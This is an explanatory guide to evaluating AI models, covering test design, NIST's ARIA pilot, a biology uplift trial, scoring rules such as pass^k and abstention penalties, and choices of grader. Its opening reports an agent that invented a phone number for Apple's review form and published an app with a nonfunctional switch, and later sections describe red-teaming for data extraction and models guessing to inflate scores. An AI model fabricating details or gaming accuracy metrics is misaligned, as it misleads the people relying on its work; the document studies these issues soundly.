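The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. A pass-or-fail score would have hidden two faults: the agent made up a phone number for Apple's review form, which was found in the logs, and the published app has a sound switch that does nothing.

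One success shows that the task is feasible, which may be enough to warn Apple about a coming flood of automated submissions. It is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed on another attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests cannot cleanly rank models, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. Repeating the test would help, but it is expensive at this scale. An experiment in which Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, cost about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend recording every intervention so that readers can tell how much of the work the agent did.

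### Comparability, external validity and cost

The NAAIMES guide draws on NIST's draft for three principles that should shape a test's protocol, the full set of procedures for running it. Comparability means that results should be meaningfully comparable between models, versions or dates. External validity means that test conditions should be as close to real use as is practical. Cost control means weighing thoroughness against computing and staff time, for example when deciding how many items to include and how often to repeat them.

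These principles can conflict, as they did when UK AISI tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the institute wanted to estimate time horizons, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes with a stated probability, here 80%. It limited each model to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon.

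However, a token limit lowers models' scores most on the longest tasks, which use the most tokens. UK AISI gives the example of a simulated network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model broke into it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder reports that about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens, and that some required 50 million. A well-funded attacker can pay for those tokens, so a large budget improves external validity. But using the same budget as in earlier tests makes the results comparable, and a small budget keeps costs down.

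A result at the fixed limit is suitable for tracking progress from one model to the next, but a result at a much higher limit is better evidence of danger. Evaluators who can run both tests should report the results separately and state the limit used for each. Those who can run only the test with the fixed limit should not treat a failure as proof that the model lacks the ability.

### Testing a model or a whole system

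People mostly use language models through products, which usually add instructions, documents to search, filters and an interface. Each of these can change the result, so Dow and colleagues want evaluators to specify whether they are testing a model, a system or one component of a system. The same model can also perform differently depending on which company runs it, because providers may compress it or limit how much text it can take in.

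Tests of a model are useful to everyone who might build on it, and they make it easier to trace a failure to the model. Tests of a system are more relevant to its users, but the evaluator may have to repeat them after every change to the system's instructions or documents. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) argues for studying how systems behave in different real-world settings, partly because some risks may develop only over a long relationship with a user and so would not show up in any set of single questions.

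Some failures cannot occur in a model test. If the benefits office tests Model A with no access to claimants' records, the model has no records to disclose. A perfect score for data protection would be no evidence that the finished service protects those records.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST tested whole applications in its ARIA pilot and compared three forms of test on each. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes seven applications that five organisations submitted for three scenarios: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning travel. The scenarios were harmless substitutes for more serious risks. Plot spoilers, for example, stood in for private or dangerous information.

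The three forms, which NIST calls testing levels, were:

- model testing, with a fixed script of prompts (despite its name, this tested the application too)
- red teaming, in which people tried to make the application break its rules
- field testing, in which people used it for realistic purposes of their own

Any adult living in the United States could join the red-teaming exercise, and Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled. Trained annotators marked the conversations for problems, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) presents detailed results for three applications, based on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable.

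| | Travel planner (A) | Television guide (B) | Meal planner (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

These applications are unrelated to the benefits office's Models A and B. NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each is for a different application and task. Within the columns, the travel planner and the television guide got their best scores on the scripted prompts, while the meal planner got by far its worst.

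Greenberg and colleagues suggest several explanations for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may have struggled with scripted prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled real use. NIST's detailed scores are evidence against the first explanation. Annotators answered five of the same questions about the scripted and field sessions, and on those the meal planner averaged 6.30 with the script and 2.84 in the field, so most of the gap remains even when annotators are the only judges. The script is a more likely cause. All but one of its eight prompts asked for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, with variations such as a nut allergy, a $50 budget and "the more raw, the better", while field testers planned meals they might want to eat.

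The samples were small and NIST had not yet worked out the uncertainty in the scores, so the pilot cannot establish which form of test measured the meal planner more accurately. It does show that one form may not be a safe substitute for another, even for the same application. Evaluators also cannot assume that scripted tests always make an application look better than it is. The field tests were also limited, because testers followed NIST's instructions in a test environment and did not have to eat the meal or take the trip. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

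### A randomized trial in a laboratory

Before mid-2025, models were already beating experts on some biology benchmarks, but it was unclear whether they could help a beginner do practical work in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

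The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, which is not a significant difference. When the analysis included everyone who started, no individual task showed a significant difference. Growing cells came closest, completed by 68.8% of people with AI and 55.3% of those without it.

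The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also got further through the tasks, and their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely for these users and models.

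Benchmarks could not have provided this estimate, because they don't test how people use the model. Their questions often come from experts and use technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. In the trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The trial measured typical use by novices after four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as an estimate of the worst case, which would involve more skilled users and better tools.

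The trial also took more than 22,000 paid hours, with participants attending an average of 37 sessions each. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released newer models, and the figures do not apply to them. Because a controlled trial can take this much time and money, it is most worthwhile when the claim is about people's performance and a mistake would be serious. It should also record partial progress, since counting only the nine people who finished this trial would have missed most of what happened.

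### Forms for the benefits office

The benefits office wants to know how a model will usually perform in its own service, so it doesn't need to measure the best performance a model can reach with constant expert attention. But in its first trial, the office gave both models the same instructions, which may have suited one better than the other. Model B's 30 referrals, for instance, could be due to how staff worded the instruction to refer doubtful cases.

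To check, staff spend equal time trying other wordings of the instructions with each model. They use different letters from the archive, because tuning on 70–80% of the original 200 questions would leave only 40 to 60 for the final score. Neither model does better with the new wordings, so staff keep the original instructions and the results of the first trial.

Staff then choose the form of the test for each dimension. The office needs all three kinds of task that *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes: tasks that come from live operation, tasks sampled from real use, and tasks that evaluators design because real cases would be unsafe, unethical or less precise.

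| Dimension | Form | Where the tasks come from |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Open answer | The 200 questions from past letters |
| Abstention when unsure | Test of propensity, using open answers | Past questions, plus new ones that the guidance cannot settle |
| Consistency | Open answer, with repeated and reworded questions | Past questions and staff's rewordings of them |
| Language coverage | Open answer, with bilingual caseworkers assessing a sample | Real letters where there are enough, translations elsewhere |
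| Protection of personal data | Adversarial testing of the whole system | Attacks designed by staff and advice groups, using invented claimants |

Multiple choice would make correctness easier to score, but a list of four possible deadlines would help a model that could not find the right one in the guidance. It would also hide the difference in how often A and B abstain, unless staff added an option to refer the question. The model only writes replies, so the test does not need agent tasks unless the office lets the model change a claimant's record.

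To test data protection, staff connect each model to a copy of the service filled with invented records, then pose as one claimant and try to extract another's details. They invite the advice groups to take part, since people who deal with angry former partners and dishonest landlords may think of attacks that staff would not. If an attack succeeds, the model fails the condition. If no attack succeeds, the office can report only how many people tried, for how long and by what methods.

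The model that performs best then goes into a one-month field study, where caseworkers read every reply before it goes out and record their corrections. This protects citizens during the study, but the office must ask caseworkers to correct replies as strictly as if nobody else would check them. If the office decides to keep caseworkers in the process permanently, the claim to test becomes one about people working with a model, and the office would need a small controlled trial comparing caseworkers with and without the model's drafts.

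## Turning answers into scores

Once the benefits office has replies from both models, it needs a rule for turning the replies into scores. Different rules can rank the models differently on the same replies, as the office's first trial showed. The choice of rule also affects future models, because developers use scores to choose training data and methods. If a rule gives credit for lucky guesses, developers who aim for a high score may end up with a model that guesses.

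### Scoring a single reply

Exact match gives both a blank reply and a wrong one 0, so it favours a model that always offers an answer. It can also mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, such as 3/2 instead of 1.5. Some evaluators therefore use an equality checker, a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published methodology of a commercial testing company, lists an equality checker for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions.

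Longer replies need several checks. Suppose a citizen asks whether she qualifies for a payment, how much it is and when she must apply, and the model gets her eligibility and the amount right but the deadline wrong.

| Rule | Score for a reply | Score for this reply | What the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the whole reply agrees with the reference, otherwise 0 | 0 | Answers in the expected form, including guesses |
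| Partial credit | Criteria met ÷ all criteria | 2/3 | Getting the easy parts right |
| All criteria must pass | 1 if the reply meets every criterion, otherwise 0 | 0 | Complete work |
| Partial credit with a zero condition | Criteria met ÷ all criteria, but 0 if the reply makes a named error | 0 if a wrong deadline is a named error, otherwise 2/3 | Avoiding the named error |

Partial credit separates a nearly correct answer from a complete failure, which helps when few models finish a task. But a model that got every deadline wrong and everything else right would still average 67%, and the office could not tell from that score that none of the model's letters was safe to send.

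An all-criteria rule gives an answer credit only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis uses this rule for GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 tasks in which a model answers from a long professional document. The rule makes sense when someone will act on the whole answer. However, it gives the same zero to an answer that misses one criterion out of twenty and an answer that misses all of them, and one badly written criterion can give a good answer a zero.

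A zero condition removes all credit for a task, but only for specified failures. In AutomationBench-AA, agents carry out 657 tasks in simulated business software. They earn credit for the share of objectives they complete, but get zero for any task in which they violate a guardrail (a limit on what they may do). In FrontierCode 2.0, agents write changes to open-source software, and a change that fails a "blocking" check scores zero, however well it does on the rest.

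Such a zero applies to only one task, so a serious error can still barely lower the average. An agent that completed every task but leaked personal data in 1% of them would score 99%. The office's data protection condition is stricter, because a single successful attack disqualifies the model.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Language models often give different replies to the same prompt, so evaluators may run each task several times. They can then estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed.

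Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n runs. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of these groups, C(n−c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. Therefore:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model succeeds in 7 of 10 runs on a task and k = 3, the runs can form 120 different groups of three. Only one group contains no successes, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Thirty-five groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. A seller could truthfully quote either figure. On a benchmark with many tasks, the evaluator calculates the figure for each task and averages the results.

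Skipping the counting and treating the observed 70% as the true success rate biases both estimates. This shortcut gives 97% for pass@3 (1 − 0.3³) and 34% for pass^3 (0.7³). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that it consistently underestimates pass@k. It overestimates pass^k for a similar reason. For example, if an agent that succeeds half the time runs a task once, the observed rate is either 0% or 100%, and so is the shortcut's estimate of pass^3. Those estimates average 50%, but the true value is 12.5%.

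The right metric depends on whether anyone can recognise a successful attempt. Pass@k suits a programmer with a good set of automatic tests, who can generate ten solutions and keep the one that works. It also suits an evaluator worried about an attacker who can keep trying. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that simulates customer service for shops and airlines, introduced pass^k because a company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time. The benefits office needs this too. A citizen who received three different replies could not tell which was right, so pass@3 is not useful to her. If three citizens ask the same question, pass^3 is the chance that all of them get correct advice.

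*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench's successor to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. A ratio of 1 means the agent always succeeds on any task it can do at all. The ratio makes it easier to compare the consistency of agents with different success rates, but it still depends on accuracy. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 70% chance of success on every task gets 0.49, and one with a 95% chance gets 0.90.

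### Measuring an agent's reliability

Accuracy does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives formulas for the four dimensions that the Princeton researchers recommended to NIST. Its formula for outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always completes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest therefore scores 1, while one with a 70% chance on every task scores 0.16.

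An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so high consistency is not always good. The measure is also rough with few runs. With the five runs per task that Rabanser and colleagues used, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average about 0.2 instead of 0, because on some tasks four or all five runs would have the same result by chance.

One robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. The changes included reworded instructions, renamed data fields and tools that failed 20% of the time.

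The study uses twelve metrics and covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It tests them on GAIA's 165 tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, because an earlier check found errors in the other 24. Over that period, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models often completed a task on some attempts and failed it on others, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

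These results come from only one agent set-up per benchmark. The overall score also depends on how the researchers combined the metrics. They left safety out of that score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. Even so, the study gives buyers good reason not to infer consistency from accuracy.

### Ten correct steps in a row

All-criteria rules and pass^k require several things to all go right, as does any task in which one mistake spoils the result. If such a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

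| Accuracy on each step | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ten correct steps | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

A model that raises its per-step accuracy from 90% to 95% gains 5 percentage points on a test of single steps and 25 on a test of whole tasks. If a series of models improves steadily from 50% to 99% per step, the early models all score close to zero on the whole-task test, and then scores rise sharply.

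Real errors are often not independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that success depends on a small share of tokens, citing a study in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text were decisive. If a model's errors all fall on the same few tasks, a model with 90% per-step accuracy could complete as many as 90% of its tasks. The table therefore shows how scores can behave and should not be used to predict a particular model's results.

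The same arithmetic is behind a dispute about emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. If these jumps are real, tests of small models may not predict well what the next large one can do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps come from the metric. In the GPT-3 family, for example, accuracy seemed to jump on problems with long answers, where every part of the answer had to be right. When they re-plotted results with metrics that register gradual improvement, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some jumps could be real.

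Several replies tested whether jumps still appear under a different metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at different stages of training on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice exams. It measured both accuracy and the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. Both measures began to improve only after the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

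*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed. On addition problems longer than those in training, the models split into separate groups of successes and failures, even on a continuous metric. This metric scores each answer only by its worst-predicted part, which makes it demanding, but it has no pass mark that could have created the gap.

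The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the statistical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to find jumps. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, most people would call that a jump, but the test would not count it as one. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, also finds the "mirage" argument unconvincing. Wei, whose earlier work had drawn attention to these abilities, stresses that they cannot easily be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

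Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a leap in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a leap in the underlying ability, though the replies show that the choice of metric does not explain every case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump remains after changes to the metric, the prompt and the selection of items. Whatever its cause, the jump still makes the model much more useful to someone who needs all ten steps done correctly. Tracking both per-step and whole-task success helps an evaluator see how useful the model is now and whether a rapid rise may be coming.

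### Making wrong answers cost something

Under exact match, "I don't know" scores 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The grading instructions for the other, WildBench, may still favour a fair answer with invented details over "I don't know".

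Their solution is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and score each reply as follows:

- a right answer earns 1 point
- an abstention earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points

A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points from answering. This is more than zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50% a wrong answer costs 1 point, with 75% it costs 3, and with 90% it costs 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

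The benefits office can now score its two models properly. Staff have added 300 questions from past letters to the original 200, and the published guidance settles all 500. (They score questions that the guidance cannot settle separately, because abstaining is the correct response to those.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 390 |
| Wrong | 75 | 35 |
| Abstained | 25 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
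| Points per 100 questions, t = 0.5 | 65 | 71 |
| Points per 100 questions, t = 0.75 | 35 | 57 |

To set the threshold, staff ask caseworkers how many correct automatic replies would make up for one wrong one, compared with referring all of those letters. The caseworkers say three, so a wrong answer should lose 3 points and t is 0.75. Model A then scores 400 − (3 × 75) = 175 points, or 35 per 100 questions, and Model B scores 390 − (3 × 35) = 285, or 57 per 100. The office doesn't need to be sure about the exact penalty, because B leads whenever the deduction for a wrong answer is more than a quarter of a point (t = 0.2).

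### Telling the model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues also want evaluators to state the threshold in the prompt, as some human exams do. They tested this in a later version of the paper, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty and the model should always answer, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead in accuracy came from guessing more often.

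Another experiment tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice and abstained if their two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors, but it also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the method. But when the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point for each error, the method improved all four models' scores, and Gemini's rose from 46 to 55 points per 100 questions.

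However, the method also improved all four scores when the researchers applied the same penalty without stating it, so the penalty alone was enough to make the method worthwhile. Stating the penalty also shows whether a model can adjust to it. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, although they had been told the rule and could have scored zero by never answering.

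Not telling a model about the penalty is closer to normal use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before they answer. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%, but doesn't tell the products, because it aims to measure how readily they abstain as sold. The benefits office similarly tells its models to refer doubtful cases but gives no threshold, so its scores describe the models under those instructions. If staff added a threshold, they would have to test both models again.

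### Hallucination rates

A single score that combines right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can hide how many of each a model gave. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports three numbers for Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge. The original version of the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Models answered without searching the web and were told in the prompt that abstaining was better than being wrong.

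The main score is 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions, which is the Kalai rule with a threshold of 50%. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, including partly correct answers and abstentions. It estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one.

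Model A gave wrong answers to 75 of the 100 office questions it didn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is 75%. Model B gave wrong answers to 35 of its 110, a rate of 32%. The *Nature* paper uses "hallucination rate" to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would make the rates 15% and 7%. Published hallucination rates are comparable only if the evaluators divided by the same thing.

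The Artificial Analysis version can also rise when a model improves. Suppose an update lets B correctly answer 40 of the 75 questions it used to abstain on, and nothing else changes. B still makes 35 errors, but the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly falls from 110 to 70, so its rate rises from 32% to 50%.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a main score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it does not get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind with 8%. A model can achieve a low rate by abstaining often, so the rate alone does not show how much it knows.

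The main score has its own weakness, because a model that never answers gets 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models when the test began in 2025. Only three models scored above zero then, and the best scored 4.8. Even the most cautious model, however, tried to answer 42% of the questions. Fable's score of 67 is much higher, and the current version is harder for most models because it omits questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis now uses accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components of its overall index.

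When an invented fact could do serious damage, an evaluator can combine this approach with a rule that reduces the score to zero for such an error. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, where a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every criterion.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Abstention only separates the questions a model answers from those it declines, so an evaluator can learn more by asking for a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To measure calibration, evaluators usually group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting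 each by the number of answers in its group.

A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. As the *Nature* paper points out, a model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. Calibration also doesn't show which answers to trust. If a model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help a caseworker decide which letters to check. That requires discrimination, which means the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success has the higher confidence.

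The Brier score reflects both properties. For each answer, the evaluator takes the stated confidence as a number from 0 to 1, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. For an answer given with 90% confidence, the square is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Consider three models that each get 80 of 100 questions right:

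- One reports 95% confidence every time. It is overconfident, and its Brier score is 0.18.
- One reports 80% every time. It is well calibrated but cannot discriminate, and it scores 0.16.
- One reports 95% on 80 questions, of which it gets 76 right, and 20% on the other 20, of which it gets 4 right. It is well calibrated and can discriminate, and it scores 0.07.

A model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its true confidence. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the score from 1 so that higher is better, and use the result as their overall measure of predictability.

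Errors in the answer key can distort all these measures. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly with 95% confidence looks badly overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of τ-bench airline tasks with the 26 verified ones and found that predictability was better on the verified tasks for almost every agent.

They also found that recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. If the benefits office wants to send replies automatically when a model is confident and pass the rest to a caseworker, it should first test discrimination on its own letters, because a model's confidence can be right on average and still be highest when it gets a deadline wrong.

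## Choosing who or what grades the answers

Someone or something must decide which answers are right before a scoring rule can work. A program can do this for a multiple-choice question. A letter about benefits is harder to grade, and two careful people may disagree about how good it is. Evaluators mostly use automatic checks, human experts, votes by ordinary users, or LLM judges (language models that grade other models' answers).

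| Grader | Cost | Speed | Consistency | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Work to write, then almost nothing | Seconds | Nearly always the same verdict | Faults it does not test for, and valid answers its author did not expect |
| Human experts | Up to an hour or more of a specialist's time per comparison | Days or weeks | Experts often disagree | Whatever they have no time to grade |
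| Votes | Little per vote, but a ranking needs a great many | Days or weeks | Single votes vary, large totals are steadier | Errors that voters cannot recognise |
| LLM judge | Often under a cent for a short answer | Seconds | Usually similar when repeated, but may change with the order of the answers | Errors it would make itself, and flaws in writing like its own |

### Automatic checks

Exact match is the simplest automatic check. For code, evaluators usually run unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of software gives the expected results. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks from open-source projects. In each task, an agent tries to fix a reported problem, and its patch (its set of changes to the code) succeeds if it passes the tests.

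*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how many of these patches the projects would accept. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the tasks. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had written them, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. Nobody told them whether a model or a person had written each patch.

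The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches the second time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches were only untidy, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

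The study covers only three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and its newest model dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed since. The agents also had just one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. Even so, a score of 60% on this benchmark does not mean a model can resolve 60% of real software problems without help.

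Tests can also be too strict and reject valid patches. METR checked 27 tasks for this problem and found it in only one. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from real projects can have this problem because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

### Human experts

Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to test for, but their time is expensive. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals grade work on 220 tasks from their own occupations. Each expert saw a request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by models. A comparison took over an hour on average. With three attempts by a model at each task and three graders for each attempt, evaluating one model took 1,980 comparisons.

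The experts often disagreed. The researchers recorded 1 if an expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores, so if one expert recorded a tie and the other a preference, that counted as half agreement. Average agreement between experts was 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if both had picked a winner by tossing a coin.

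An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Its margin above 50% was only about three-quarters of the experts' margin when agreeing with each other, although the raw rates are close. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

Some of the disagreement between experts probably reflects real differences in taste, since they considered style and layout as well as accuracy. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind because, for example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

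Expert grading is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, notes that a new group of experts would produce different numbers. As the original experts become unavailable, it gets harder to add new models without repeating the whole study.

### Votes and the Bradley–Terry model

Voting replaces a few expert graders with many ordinary users. On Chatbot Arena, a website described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Because no visitor compares every language model, a statistical model is used to turn the votes into a ranking.

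The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a positive number called its strength. If models i and j have strengths sᵢ and sⱼ, then:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose the benefits office asks citizens to choose between letters from Models A and B, and the votes give A a strength of 3 and B a strength of 2. The chance that a citizen prefers A's letter is 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. We can also use these strengths to predict comparisons that nobody has made. If B has the same 3-to-2 advantage over a third model, C, then A's odds against C are 9 to 4, a 69% chance of winning. Leaderboards often convert strengths to a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, A's 60% chance against B is a lead of about 70 points.

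The calculation assumes that a single strength score describes each model. It therefore cannot represent cases where model A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or where A is better at explaining rules and B is better at calculating amounts.

A preference also leaves out most of what the office needs to know. Citizens may prefer A because it answers questions that B refers to a caseworker, without knowing that some of those answers are wrong. A vote doesn't show how much better the winner was, or whether either letter was good enough to send. The result also depends on who votes and what they ask, and developers can tune models to win votes. Voting works better for questions that the user is best placed to judge, such as which of two explanations is easier to follow.

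### LLM judges and rubrics

An LLM judge reads a question and an answer, often with a reference answer and a rubric, and returns a verdict. The judges tested in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. At those prices, grading 10,000 letters with 2,000 input tokens each would cost $3 to $100, plus a little for the verdicts.

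A rubric replaces a broad question, such as "Is this letter accurate and helpful?", with specific criteria, such as "The letter gives 30 June as the last day to apply." The broad question leaves the judge to decide what matters, whereas a judge can check a specific criterion and a caseworker can dispute it. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), attorneys wrote an average of about nine yes-or-no criteria for each of 413 legal questions. They considered each criterion necessary for a correct answer and all of them together sufficient. Each question, with its reference answer and rubric, took about four hours of attorneys' time. Attorneys therefore still do much of the expert work, but once per question instead of once per answer.

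A judge can also compare two answers directly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* notes that grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between them, and that the scores may shift if the judge model changes. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 190 for twenty.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys newer judges that carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict. Such a judge might look up a deadline in the office's guidance instead of relying on the text it was given.

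### Position, length and own style

Judges that compare two answers may favour one position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs, each shown in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. Some of those pairs may have been nearly equal in quality, but the judges could not call a tie.

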